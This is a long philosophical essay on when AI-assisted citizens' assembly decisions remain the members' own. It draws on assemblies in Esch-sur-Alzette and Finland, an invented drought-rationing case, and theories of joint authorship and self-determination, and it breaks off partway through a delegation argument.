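# When does an AI-assisted group decision remain the group's own?

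## How groups deliberate and where AI enters

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to resemble the public, who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations, usually to a public authority. Deliberating means exchanging reasons with other people before deciding together, whereas people answering an opinion poll don't have to listen to each other. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report that there have been over 1,000 assemblies and similar bodies worldwide. Universities, museums and pension funds have held them too, though most people associate them with governments.

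Assembly organisers have begun to use AI systems to condense briefing papers, take notes at the tables and help draft the text members vote on. An assembly's authority rests largely on the idea that its conclusions are the members' own, so it matters how much of this work AI can do before the conclusions stop being theirs. Committees and online forums face the same difficulty, but assemblies are the easiest to study because they move through fixed stages and leave a record at most of them.

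### From the lottery to the handover

Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second-largest city, held its first assembly between March and June 2026, on how public spaces could strengthen community life. *Esch Citizens Assembly* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) documented it for the city. Anton and Thielen's firm, Snakke & Co., designed and ran the process.

The city first invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 and over, and 551 registered. From this group, the organisers picked a panel of about 40 that mirrored the city in gender, age, nationality, education, neighbourhood and length of residence. This second step is needed because volunteers are not a random sample, but it only partly corrects for this. For a Finnish assembly on household energy use, held in early 2025, 186 of 8,000 invited people volunteered. Jäske, Leino and colleagues (2025), who helped organise the assembly, acknowledge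 in *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* ("AI in support of deliberative citizen discussion") that men and university graduates were over-represented even after balancing.

Members then learn about the issue. In Esch, they heard from the head of the city's urban development division, walked through streets and squares together, and on another day listened to people who had faced social or physical barriers in public places. A briefing gives non-specialists a shared set of facts, and whoever compiles it decides which facts to include.

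Most of the talking happens at small tables, where a facilitator runs the discussion without being a member of the deciding group. The Esch facilitators explained tasks, kept time, drew out quieter people and helped each table turn its observations into written proposals. Anton and Thielen call their stance "constructive neutrality", meaning that facilitators protect the process and leave the recommendations to the members. Process and content are hard to separate, though, because a facilitator who sorts thirty cards under eight headings makes some choices about content.

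When drafting began in Esch, three thematic sessions produced 91 "guiding ideas", which became 30 drafting ideas under four themes. The members used these to write 12 recommendations with 80 sub-actions. The city administration then assessed every sub-action. It judged 52 feasible as written and 6 not feasible at present, and wanted changes or clarification on the rest. Members could keep, amend, merge or drop any sub-action.

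In the vote, each member could agree, register a minor concern, or stand up to make a serious objection. A recommendation would fail if more than eight people objected. Eight is a fifth of a 40-member assembly, but the published tallies for each part of the first recommendation add up to 28 votes. Blocking a part would therefore have taken nine objections, nearly a third of those voting.

On 25 June 2026 the members presented the package in public and handed it to the city. Most assemblies lose control of the result at this point, whether or not they use AI, because they advise and somebody else decides. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* reports that citizen participation in general is often disconnected from actual policy-making.

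### Five points of entry

Most of the new tools rest on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can summarise, translate or draft. It will also produce a plausible answer to the group's question even when nobody has given it the members' views. The answer it produces in that case is its model default.

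An AI system can affect an assembly's decision by selecting information, prompting speakers, summarising table discussions, drafting recommendations and speaking for absent members. Before AI arrived, staff who were not members did much of the work in the first four tasks. The fair comparison is therefore with an assembly that had human help, not with one that did everything itself.

**Selecting information.** The Finnish organisers used ChatGPT 4o to condense the government's medium-term climate plan for the members' reading pack. They asked for 700 to 1,000 words, but the first attempts came to about 300 and covered the themes rather haphazardly. The organisers reworded the request, chose one of several versions of about 500 words, and added details by hand. Both the model and the organisers therefore selected what the members read.

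ChatGPT also filtered members' questions to the experts, which limited what members could find out. At the first meeting, nine small groups wrote as many questions as they liked, and the model reduced them to nine, which the host put to the panel. In one round of the third meeting, the facilitators had it condense each group's list to two questions. Members could not change the wording and could only choose which question to ask first and which to hold in reserve.

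**Prompting speakers.** Assemblies in Japan have used Cartographer, an app from the developer Plural Reality. According to Chwalisz and colleagues, after an expert's talk each member works alone on the app, answering questions about what they think and what they do not yet understand. Everyone at the table then looks at all the answers on a large screen before the conversation starts, so that the most confident speaker does not set its direction. Online, Stanford University's deliberation platform and Frankly send a private nudge to participants who have been silent for a while. Shutaro Aoyama, one of Cartographer's developers, worries that the method can become "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience, or ease of use), because the order of the questions and the language of the summaries affect what people go on to think.

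**Summarising the tables.** DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) describes how a phone in the middle of each table ran Dembrane, a platform that transcribes and summarises conversation. Members could pause the recording. At the end of each discussion, they reviewed the analysis with their facilitator and corrected its mistakes. The tables then used the corrected versions, translated where necessary, to report to the full assembly. The transcript did not identify speakers, which protects privacy but means that a sentence in the summary can be traced to a table but not to a person.

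These sources are sympathetic to AI-assisted deliberation. DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes assemblies, helped to design the one in Esch, and a co-founder of Dembrane co-wrote *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. Even so, Chwalisz and colleagues report considerable unease among practitioners. One facilitator told them that clustering ideas into themes "is the heart of the process", and that a result produced without it would be worse. Zakia Elvang, of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy, fears a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and conclusions that are supposed to be theirs.

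**Drafting recommendations.** The Finnish assembly gave ChatGPT a larger role in the factual part of its statement than in the recommendations. For the factual part, ChatGPT grouped 27 claims from the members and condensed them to at most ten, which the members edited before voting eight into the text. For the recommendations, it only grouped more than 120 drafts under headings. Members spent two days merging and rewriting these, adopted 22, and passed the whole statement unanimously. Unlike sorting, condensing can remove a proposal before anyone has argued against it.

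In Esch the organisers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for "document processing, structuring, and drafting support", which could mean anything from tidying the layout to composing sentences. The facilitation team checked all AI-assisted output. The published text appears to include at least one leftover note from a drafter to an editor. According to a sentence under the first recommendation, a proposed limit on parking hours "should not be presented as an adopted element unless confirmed elsewhere". The sentence refers to the final voting table, so it was written after the members had voted, but it doesn't show whether a person or Claude wrote it. Other systems go further than drafting support. The Habermas Machine, for example, composes a group's statement from opinions that its members have written separately.

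**Speaking for absent members.** An AI representative is an AI agent that takes part in a deliberation on behalf of an absent person. There is little evidence of their use so far. Chwalisz and colleagues find growing interest and discuss proposals to train a model on someone's stated preferences or have it voice the view of people who are not in the room, but they name no assembly that has done either. They also doubt that it would work. In the Irish assembly on abortion, members heard from people whose lives the law had affected, and a generated character could hardly have moved them in the same way.

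### The water assembly

The following case is invented. It allows one feature to change while everything else stays fixed, which real assemblies never do.

A district normally uses 100 units of water a day, of which households take 30, farms 50 and industry 20. A drought has cut the supply to 70. The water authority picks 30 residents by lot and promises to carry out whatever division they adopt by majority vote. They meet over two weekends, at five tables of six.

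AI is available at all five points. Before the first weekend, it condenses 400 pages on the reservoir, the crops and the factories to a dozen. At the tables, it prompts silent members for their views and follows up on vague answers. Between the weekends, it merges the five conversations into one summary, and on the last weekend it drafts the rationing plan. Two members are dairy farmers who cannot leave their herds on the final day, so an AI representative argues in their place, based on what they said earlier.

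A change at an early stage can affect the later ones. If the dozen pages leave out that the factories could reuse their cooling water, no table is likely to propose a deep cut for industry. If none does, the summary and the draft will not contain one either, however faithfully the AI records what people said.

### Ownership, quality and satisfaction

In the city's feasibility review, Anton and Thielen write, the assembly "remained the owner of its recommendations" because its members, not the officials, made the final judgement. Ownership in this sense depends on whether the members' own reasons and choices settled the decision. It is easy to confuse with whether the decision is good or whether the participants liked the process.

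The Finnish assembly shows why participants' ratings cannot be used to measure ownership. After each of the first three meetings, members used scales from 0 to 10 to rate the questions that had gone to the experts. At the second meeting, they wrote the questions without AI.

| Meeting | Who put the questions into final form | Useful | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT, from the groups' lists | 7.90 | 8.24 |
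| Second | The members | 5.59 | 5.41 |
| Third | ChatGPT, from the groups' lists | 4.43 | 4.72 |

The questions at the second meeting were clearly the members' own, but they scored far below ChatGPT's from the first. These scores don't establish who writes better questions, because the topics differed. Jäske and colleagues suspect that novelty raised the first meeting's scores, and that the broad questions that suited an introduction to the energy system were no longer enough once the group had moved on to energy poverty. Members commenting on the third meeting complained that the AI had made their questions "too general" and too nice. Their opinion of AI in the discussions fell at that point, then returned almost to its starting level by the end.

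Research designs tend to cover the other two matters better than ownership. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment with about 400 Finnish university students in spring 2026. The researchers vary whether AI helps participants learn and whether it helps integrate their viewpoints. They measure knowledge, attitudes, trust, the perceived quality of the deliberation and how participants evaluate the result. A group could do well on all of these measures even if the content of its text came from the model.

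A better decision can also be less the group's own. Chwalisz and colleagues consider a tool that produces a measurably better recommendation, which members understand but could not have produced themselves. They ask when a commissioner should accept less ownership for better quality, and think there is no single answer. The question is hard partly because the gain in quality is real, and someone who cares only about the reservoir has no reason to refuse it.

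A variant of the water case separates all three. By the second weekend, most of the 30 residents favour a 30 per cent cut for everybody, because it is simple and nobody can call it favouritism. That would leave households with 21 units, farms with 35 and industry with 14. Overnight, a fault cuts the drafting tool off from the table summaries. It has only the question and the briefing, so it drafts the model's default allocation of 24 units for households, 38 for farms and 8 for industry. The members believe the draft condenses their discussion. It is well written and they are tired, so they adopt it by 27 votes to 3 and rate the process nine out of ten.

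As it happens, the district's orchards die if farms receive less than 37 units, and the factories can reuse enough cooling water to run on 8, so the plan saves trees that the equal cut would have killed. The decision is good, and the participants are happy with how they reached it. But nothing they said to one another contributed to it, and they approved it while mistaken about where the text came from. If they had noticed the fault, thrown out the draft and voted for the equal cut after a bad-tempered afternoon, the decision would have been their own, even though the orchards would have died and the ratings would have been poor.

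## What makes a group the author of its decision

After the drafting fault, the 30 residents had a good water plan, had approved it and were pleased with the process, but the decision wasn't their own. To say exactly what it lacked, we need an account of how several people can author something together. The political philosophers Lovett and Zuehl offer one in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (2022), where they try to explain why it is good for citizens to govern themselves, apart from any benefits that follow. Their answer is joint authorship. People are joint authors of an outcome when their shared intentions bring it about in the right way.

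Lovett and Zuehl write about citizens and states and do not discuss assemblies that use drafting tools. Applying their account to the water assembly therefore extends it, and in places depends on choices they leave open.

### The legislative algorithm

Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. They grant that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to replace its legislature with this "legislative algorithm", but they think its citizens would lose something if it did.

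In their view, the citizens lose the ability to shape the rules they live under. The loss can't lie in the results, which are excellent by stipulation, or in some people having power over others, because everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm. Nor does it seem to be a loss of freedom from coercion, since coercion is plausibly something one agent does to another, and a mere algorithm isn't an agent. On this view, old constitutions that bind the living to the wishes of the dead raise a similar problem.

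Even if the algorithm's laws happened to be exactly the ones the citizens want, the citizens wouldn't be their authors. Similarly, if a lottery assigned a woman the husband she would have picked, she still wouldn't have picked him. People are authors of a result only if their wish for it helped cause it.

The same thing can happen with water. Suppose that on the morning of the vote, the authority's software works out a division on its own and sets the valves to the equal cut that most members favour (21 units for households, 35 for farms and 14 for industry). They have what they want, but they haven't decided anything, and the software would have set the valves the same way if they had wanted something else.

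### What it takes to share an intention

For the intention itself, Lovett and Zuehl adapt an account by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Several people jointly intend to do something when they meet three conditions:

1. Each of them aims at their doing it together.
2. Each has a plan to contribute, and the plans are compatible.
3. They are responsive to one another: most of them will do their part just in case they think enough others will do theirs for it to help.

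Two partners who want their house blue meet all three conditions if one plans to paint the front and back, the other plans to paint the sides, and neither would start without the other. Neither needs to want to paint the house alone, so a joint intention is more than two private intentions with the same content.

Whether the residents share an aim depends on how one describes it. All 30 aim to adopt a rationing plan together, and by the second weekend, say, 20 of them also aim to adopt the equal cut together. The aim of adopting a plan helped cause the vote on the faulty draft, so the members are joint authors of the fact that the district has a plan and that a majority passed it, but not of the 24, 38 and 8 units. Lovett and Zuehl make a similar distinction for a community that lets its elders rule and could easily remove them. Its members author the elders' rule, but not the elders' policies,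 unless they determine those too. An assembly that agrees to let an AI model settle the numbers is in a similar position, although it also matters whether the assembly can withdraw its permission later.

Members can have compatible plans without agreeing on the numbers. A farmer may plan to argue for more irrigation and a factory worker for less, as long as both plan to accept the vote. But if 10 members plan to walk out rather than accept any cut for farms, while the other 20 plan to pass a cut with everyone's support, the plans can't all succeed. An AI summary that left out the planned walkout would wrongly suggest that all 30 had a joint intention.

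Responsiveness depends on what members know about one another. One resident may accept 21 units for households only because she has heard the farmers say they will accept 35. Suppose instead that the members never meet, and each tells an app how much the farms should get. Twenty say 30 units and ten say 45. The app averages the answers and reports 35, a figure that nobody proposed. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List calls such a result an aggregate attitude, a summary that a rule produces from individual attitudes. If the app used the median instead, it would report 30.

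An observer can ascribe aggregate attitudes to people who share nothing but a date of birth. A common attitude, by contrast, is one that everybody in the group holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe the others hold, and so on. Thirty people who watch each other raise their hands come close to meeting this condition. Lovett and Zuehl think such full common knowledge is too much to ask of large groups, but they don't settle what weaker condition should replace it.

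But when an AI system carries all the messages between members, they know each other's intentions only through its reports. List describes groups in which a practice survives because people who privately dislike it believe that everyone else supports it. Similarly, if the merged summary wrongly showed that the other tables favoured the equal cut, members who disliked it might vote for it because they thought the others supported it.

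Some members author a decision more fully than others. If the equal cut passes by 20 votes to 10, it expresses the intention of the 20. Lovett and Zuehl accept this, but add that people who lose a vote can still author the general character of a policy. Britons who disagree about whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion can jointly author its existence. Likewise, the ten outvoted residents can author the decision to ration water by majority vote, though not the farms' 35 units.

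### From the intention to the outcome

The members' intention must also cause the outcome in a normal way. Suppose the tables support the equal cut so loudly that the software mistakes the noise for a breakdown of the meeting and activates an emergency plan that the authority wrote years ago. By chance, that plan is also an equal cut. The members' intention has then caused what they intended, but only by accident. Philosophers call such causal routes "deviant", and Lovett and Zuehl concede that such routes are hard to define.

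Their example is a third party who constantly arranges the world so that people's joint intentions come true. They say only that this "may not count" as the people expressing those intentions. The caution is reasonable, because the water authority is also a third party, and it has promised to carry out whatever the members adopt. The assembly is still the author of its plan when the authority's engineers carry it out.

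One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the members' own plans rely on the third party to act. This test goes beyond what Lovett and Zuehl propose. The residents vote because they expect the authority to act on the vote. If an AI system listened to the tables and quietly did whatever the residents seemed to want, their plan to argue and vote would play no part in the outcome. A drafting tool passes the test, and so counts as a normal route, when the members have asked it to write up what they have settled and can see whether it has done so. Some cases remain awkward, such as a write-up that decides a point the members had left open.

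The intention doesn't have to be wise. Lovett and Zuehl reject the idea that people author only what they have good reason to do, since people also make bad choices of their own. The equal cut would therefore have been the residents' own decision, even though orchards would have died.

The members' aims and convictions have to be authentic. People who feel fundamentally alienated from their own aims, or who have been manipulated into their convictions, are poorly placed to author anything. Lovett and Zuehl don't choose among the theories of authenticity, which leaves some AI cases undecided. Suppose again that the briefing leaves out the factories' reusable cooling water. If a factory owner arranged the omission, manipulation helped produce the members' preference for the equal cut. If the model merely dropped a paragraph, nobody manipulated the members, but they read the same pages and reach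 the same view.

According to Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, people govern themselves only if they are sufficiently aware of the consequences of their choices and those choices are in some sense independent of outside influence. The accidental omission violates the first condition, because the members don't realise that they could spare the farms at little cost to industry.

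On independence, Lovett cites a study of American voters by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz. Before a televised debate in October 2000, about 70 per cent of the public favoured letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Al Gore opposed this, and almost all of his strongest supporters who learned of his position adopted it. If members came to trust an AI facilitator as those voters trusted Gore, they could adopt its view in the same way. But an assembly calls in experts so that they can change what members think, so independence can't mean that nobody outside the group influenced them.

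### Options, and an intervention that never happens

People author a choice more fully when their options were adequate. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Lovett and Zuehl consider how much the options differ and how many of them are at least decent. Someone choosing among five hundred nearly identical breakfast cereals has little authorship because the options barely differ, and someone choosing between an engineering career and being shot has little because only one option is decent. An AI tool that offered three drafts could fail the first test if the drafts were too similar, such as divisions of 21, 35 and 14 units, of 22, 35 and 13, and of 21, 34 and 15.

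For Lovett and Zuehl, a group's options are adequate if the people choosing see them as different and acceptable. They don't discuss the difficulty this creates for AI-assisted decisions. Members who have never heard of the reusable cooling water may find the drafts in front of them varied enough. Their options would then pass this subjective test, even though the briefing left out the best one. The condition therefore needs to be combined with Lovett's point about knowledge.

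A group also has an option only if its members can coordinate on it. The labourers who built the pyramids could not, as a group, decide to build cubes or go home, because anyone who started to organise the others would have faced execution. Timing can have a similar but milder effect in an assembly. If the AI's draft arrives ten minutes before the final vote, a member with an objection can't find out whether 15 others share it, the number she would need for a majority.

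The hardest case is one where nothing goes wrong in the actual meeting, but the group would have been overruled if it had decided differently. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a country that elects a right-wing party. If the Communists had won instead, another state would have overthrown them and installed the right-wing party. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt originated this kind of example to argue that a person can be responsible for something she could not have avoided, but Lovett and Zuehl regard the people's joint authorship in their case as "impaired".

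Suppose someone at the authority has set the water assembly's software to replace any figure for industry below 14 units with 14, both in the draft and at the valves. The members don't know this. They argue and settle on the equal cut for their own reasons, and the tool records their decision accurately. Their intention has caused the outcome in a normal way, and nobody has manipulated them. But if they had chosen 8 units for industry, industry would have received 14.

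By Lovett and Zuehl's reasoning, the members' authorship is impaired but not absent. The extent of the impairment seems to depend on what the hidden limit covers, though Lovett and Zuehl don't make this distinction. The members could have moved water freely between households and farms, so the limit affects their authorship of that split much less than their authorship of the industrial figure.

Someone who follows Frankfurt can answer that the hidden setting did nothing, so it would be odd if it affected whose decision this was. An opponent can reply that authorship depends partly on what people are able to do, and the members were unable to give industry less than 14 units. A published legal minimum would have removed the same options, but the members could have argued about it. Whichever side is right, comparing the draft with the transcripts would not reveal the hidden setting, because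 the two agree.

### Whether anyone controls a collective choice

All of this assumes that people can author something they don't individually control. Lovett and Zuehl attribute the opposite view to Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher who explains the value of democracy by equality. The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. To author some part of one's life, a person must control it, and not merely contribute to it.
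2. In a collective decision, no member controls the outcome. Each has only a say.
3. So no member is an author of a collective decision.

The vote on the equal cut makes premise 2 hard to deny. The count was 20 to 10, so any one of the 20 could have voted the other way without changing the result.

A related objection relies only on causation. It holds that authors must cause what they author, and that a single voter causes nothing because a single vote makes no difference. Lovett and Zuehl reply that this idea of a cause is too narrow. If 20 people push a car and 16 would have been enough, each of the 20 still helped to move it. A vote for the winning side is a partial cause in the same sense.

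Partial causation doesn't answer the objection about control, because on that account nobody is in control. To answer it, Lovett and Zuehl reject premise 1. They argue that control matters when one person is to be the sole author of something, such as a career, but that joint authors only need to share an intention that shapes the result. In a jazz quartet, no player controls the music, but when the drummer changes tempo, the clarinettist does too. If the quartet succeeds in playing something beautiful, all four players are authors of its beauty.

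A critic could object that authoring one's own life may be good precisely because it is up to oneself, in which case joint authorship lacks that value. But Lovett and Zuehl's examples of music, marriage and business partnership suggest that people value making things together even when no individual controls the result. The comparison is less convincing when they extend it to a country of 300 million. An assembly of 30 people who hear and answer one another is much more like a musical quartet, so the objection has less force there than against national elections.

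The reply also bears on how much an AI system may contribute. For Lovett and Zuehl, the extent of people's authorship depends on how much their joint intention influenced the outcome, not on the size of each person's share. A drafting tool doesn't end the members' authorship merely by contributing, since their intention can be one partial cause among several. It does reduce their authorship if it settles what their intention would otherwise have settled. If the members decide that the farms must get enough water to keep the orchards alive, and the tool calculates that this means 37 units, the substance of that figure still comes from them. If they decide only that the plan should be "fair", and the tool supplies all three numbers, very little of the substance comes from them.

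Each author must still have some causal influence of their own, however small. A member would have none if they missed the vote and the tool dropped their remarks before anyone else heard or read them.

### Groups as agents, citizens as authors

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. If so, a decision might belong to a group because the group made it, even if it matches no joint intention of the members. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, distinguishes group agents from people who merely act together. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child share an intention, but nothing about them as a group settles what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company or a church has standing procedures for settling such questions. The water assembly falls in between,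 because it has a voting rule that can deal with surprises but exists for only one question and then disbands. A standing committee fits the description of a group agent better.

On Pettit's account, a group agent needs a voice that its members go along with. When that voice states what the group believes or intends, it gives the group that attitude rather than reporting one the group already had. Majority voting alone can't always supply such a voice, because votes on logically linked questions may contradict each other. The members may then have to discuss which result to give up, and the group can end up with a position that most of them rejected. List adds that a group agent can have attitudes on matters that most of its members are unaware of.

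Pettit's remarks on a simpler case count against using this to defend the faulty draft. The defence would be that the members went along with the text, so it became the group's voice, and the 24, 38 and 8 units were the group's decision. Pettit doesn't discuss such a case, but he notes that if a group follows a single spokesperson in everything, one might describe the result as a dictator whom other people have empowered, not as a group agent. The same description would suit an assembly that passes whatever its drafting tool writes.

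Lovett and Zuehl also object to group-agent views for a different reason. On these views, the group's will is distinct from the will of every member, so even if the group is autonomous, it is mysterious why its autonomy should be good for any of them. Joint intentions avoid this problem because they belong to individuals, although each person's intention depends on the attitudes of the others.

Pettit's work suggests a reply, though he did not write it as an answer to them. When members resolve a contradiction among their votes, they make a new choice together, and he stresses that they remain "ultimately in charge". The group's autonomy matters to the members because they are the ones who make up its mind. This reply is convincing for a small assembly that works through its own contradictions. It is weaker for a large company, where a committee may resolve them without most members knowing,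 and it fails if an AI model picks which vote to give up. The dispute about whether groups are agents therefore makes less difference to AI-assisted decisions than one might expect, because the reply works only where the members themselves decided.

Habermas (1999) argues in *Between Facts and Norms* that people subject to law can be autonomous only if they can understand themselves, in exercising their civic rights, as authors of the norms that bind them. Public discussion makes this possible. It must be open to all, give everyone equal rights to speak, require sincerity and be decided only by the better argument. A norm is valid only if everyone it might affect "could agree as participants in rational discourses".

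Habermas makes legitimacy depend on procedures that link decisions to actual deliberation, so a model can't replace the meeting by calculating what everybody would agree to, even though that "could" might suggest this when read alone. Lovett and Zuehl reject hypothetical agreement outright, because a policy that people would endorse if they were better informed doesn't express the will they actually have.

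The accounts differ on whether residents outside the assembly can be authors of its decision. Lovett and Zuehl doubt that a legislature filled by lottery could make the wider public authors of its laws, because the intentions of everyone outside it would have no influence on them. By that reasoning, the rationing plan can belong to the 30 members but not to the district. Habermas locates popular sovereignty in the exchange between public debate and formal decision-making, rather than in "the people" as a body, so other residents might count as authors if their arguments reached the assembly. On either account, people can feel like authors of a decision without being so, as the 27 members who passed the faulty draft did.

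Reiter takes a still stricter view in *The Authorship Principle*, arguing that even elected representatives separate citizens from the power to make laws, and that nobody whom a law doesn't affect may exercise binding authority over it. A drought doesn't leave an AI model short of water, so applying Reiter's rule to the model would let it advise the assembly but never settle the numbers.

### If only equality or results matter

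Some philosophers think joint authorship is the wrong thing to worry about. Kolodny holds that unequal political power helps create a social hierarchy like a caste system, and that democracy is valuable in itself because it avoids this. According to Bistagnino's *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (2025), Kolodny argues in his later book *The Pecking Order* that representative democracy can avoid relations of inferiority if citizens keep enough control over decisions. A fault that replaces every member's view with a model's default doesn't raise any member above another. Kolodny's view of old constitutions is similar. According to Lovett and Zuehl, he thinks the control they give past generations is a problem only if it has bad effects.

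The case against this view rests on the sense that something is missing under the legislative algorithm. It offers no conclusive argument to readers who don't share that sense, and Lovett and Zuehl acknowledge that some philosophers find the example too fantastic to judge. Lovett has another example, without a deity, in which the voters in a democracy know nothing about politics and take all their opinions from elites, who happen to be competent and benevolent technocrats. Elections change who is in office, but whoever wins carries out the best policies. Votes are equal and the results are good, but Lovett still thinks it would be better if the citizens were more informed, rational and independent.

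A group can also be the author of its decision when its members don't have an equal say. John Stuart Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes, and Lovett and Zuehl think nothing in such a system would stop citizens from forming joint intentions and carrying them out. A water assembly in which only farmers had two votes could be the author of its plan and still wrong its other members. So people who care about equality are right that authorship is not all that matters.

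In a drought, people who care only about results have a strong case, because they can point to the orchards that survived. Lovett and Zuehl accept that better results can outweigh joint authorship, which they treat as one good among several. They also concede that there is much to be said for the legislative algorithm, and they are open to the idea that a bad decision is even worse when it is people's own.

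In practice, someone who cares only about equality will often object to the AI as well. The legislative algorithm comes from a deity, but people choose a drafting tool and write its instructions, and a member who could do that alone would have more power than the other 29. The two views differ when nobody has used the tool to get their way, as with the drafting fault. Kolodny could then complain only if the plan turned out badly, whereas Lovett and Zuehl could complain that nobody in the room had decided how to divide the water.

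## What self-determination requires beyond authorship

The water authority could let the 30 residents write every word of their plan and still keep most of the power for itself. Suppose it sets the question, the timetable, the voting rule and the AI system that runs the table discussions, and refuses to change any of them. It can also reject the plan and make the residents start again. The residents argue, settle on the equal cut for their own reasons and write it up by hand. Their shared intention produced the text, so they are its joint authors. But they had no say in how they worked, and the plan stands only because the authority happens to like it.

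Now suppose the authority leaves the members to organise themselves. On the first morning they all vote to let an AI model divide the water, and they keep the right to overrule or dismiss it. The model gives households 24 units, farms 38 and industry 8, and the members let this stand. Nobody has taken the decision away from them, even though they didn't author the numbers.

The members who delegated have more collective self-determination, which is a group's control over what it decides, how it decides, and whether the decision stands. Authorship depends on where the content came from, while self-determination also depends on powers the members may never use, such as the power to dismiss the model. Pettit and the political philosopher Anna Stilz explain this control differently. Both write about states, which can tax and imprison people, so their conclusions don't always fully apply to an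 assembly.

### Sharing control over power

*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) argues that a benevolent despot who gives people good laws and leaves them alone still dominates them, because they enjoy their freedom only as long as the despot is willing. Domination in this sense is having the power to interfere in someone's choices at will, even without ever using it. A ruler of excellent character has this power too, since good people can become corrupt or weak-willed. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), which responds to a challenge from Kolodny, presents domination as a matter of degree, and any amount of it makes a person less free.

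People can also interfere without dominating. In Pettit's example, you spend too much on weekend trips abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only with a week's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, they stop you from travelling, but they are following your instructions.

No citizen can set the state's terms alone, because everyone else has an equal claim to set them. Pettit therefore wants everyone to have equal access to a system of influence that constrains the state in ways anyone willing to live with others as equals can accept. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2012) argues that people's influence must be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. Roughly, each person must have a share in it, it must not depend on the government's goodwill, and it must affect what the government does.

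Pettit's "tough-luck test" is meant to show whether people have enough control. Suppose a farmer wanted 45 units for the farms, but the equal cut passes and they get 35. If she had the same access to the process as everyone else, and the process made the group weigh her claim, she can regard the result as bad luck, like the drought. But if someone had instructed the AI facilitator to cut short any talk of the orchards, she would have good reason to resent the result.

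This account lets an organiser choose the AI facilitator. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) supports appointing impartial, qualified people to specialised public roles, provided that transparent procedures set their briefs and impose suitable checks. Electing them could give them motives that conflict with the job. Assembly members don't need to elect their facilitator either, but they should be able to read its instructions, and the organiser shouldn't be able to change these alone partway through. A promise not to change them wouldn't be enough, because the assembly would still depend on the organiser's goodwill, as subjects depend on a kind despot's.

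Pettit accepts that freedom to leave might prevent domination in principle, but thinks it infeasible between countries because moving is difficult and every state controls its borders. A member who dislikes the arrangement can easily leave an assembly, but if the farmer leaves, her water will still be rationed under whatever plan the others adopt.

The drafting fault is awkward for Pettit's account. On that account, an agent can dominate people only if it understands that they face choices and can decide whether to interfere. Pettit counts a household robot that rearranges the furniture as an agent, but it doesn't meet this condition. Whether a language model does is disputed, but either way nobody, human or machine, chose to cut the drafting tool off from the table summaries. A member who lost out could almost literally call it tough luck. Pettit can still object that the system of control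 was too weak, because nothing forced the final text to reflect what the members wanted. But that objection applies to whoever set up the process, and it would be just as valid if the tool had happened to work that night.

### Living under rules one accepts

Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, doubts that a small share of control makes anybody self-governing. If you are one of many diners voting on what you will eat, you are less autonomous than if you order for yourself. She therefore thinks political self-determination depends on a shared "political will", which people have when they intend to cooperate in a common enterprise and endorse general policies for running it. They are self-determining if this will robustly corresponds to their institutions and they are free to deliberate and form their own judgements. Interviewed by Morales-Gálvez (2021) in *Territoriality,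 Sovereignty and Secession*, she explains that people can share such a will without agreeing on particular laws, so ordinary political disagreement doesn't threaten it.

Stilz writes that she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she wants the department to decide together by the procedures its members have accepted. If the dean overruled them, she would feel disrespected even if the dean appointed the candidate she had wanted. An organiser that overrode the members' choice of facilitator would treat them the same way, even if its own choice ran better meetings.

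Giving everyone a vote doesn't always solve this. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) imagines that France had annexed Libya in 2011, governed it justly and given Libyans full democratic rights. Suppose too that a majority across both countries, almost all of them French, had approved the annexation beforehand. Stilz thinks it would still have been objectionable, because people have an interest in creating their institutions together, as "makers", as well as in benefiting from them, as "takers". Similarly, if the water authority let its 300 employees vote alongside the 30 members on whether an AI system should run the tables, every member would have a vote, but the employees could always outvote them.

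However, the members can't choose an assembly's first procedures, because they aren't a group until an organiser brings them together. Stilz similarly argues that a people forms only when institutions get individuals to cooperate and they come to value doing so. Even an arrangement that began with force can win acceptance. Stilz cites Hawaii, where American plantation owners overthrew the monarchy in 1893, but more than nine in ten voters later supported statehood. So an AI facilitator isn't an imposition merely because the organiser picked it. After the first session, the members could discuss it without the organiser in the room and vote on whether to keep it. If they have no real chance to refuse the facilitator, their acceptance is only weak evidence that they endorse it.

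The two accounts differ most over trust. Stilz holds that people can be self-determining under a monarch if they freely agree that the monarch is especially wise and good at interpreting their shared commitments, and if the monarch's decisions are reasonable elaborations of those commitments. An assembly might relate to an AI model in the same way. Pettit would still want every member to share equally in controlling the model, however much they all admired it. But Stilz also requires some way for the people to revoke their authorisation, such as a procedure for amending the constitution, which brings the two accounts closer together.

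### The delegation argument

If a people can delegate to a monarch, an assembly can presumably delegate to a drafter. This suggests an argument for AI drafting:

1. A group may hire a human drafter, and the text is still the group's own.
2. An AI drafter doesn't differ from a human one in any relevant way.
3. So a draft by an AI system that the group has authorised is the group's own.

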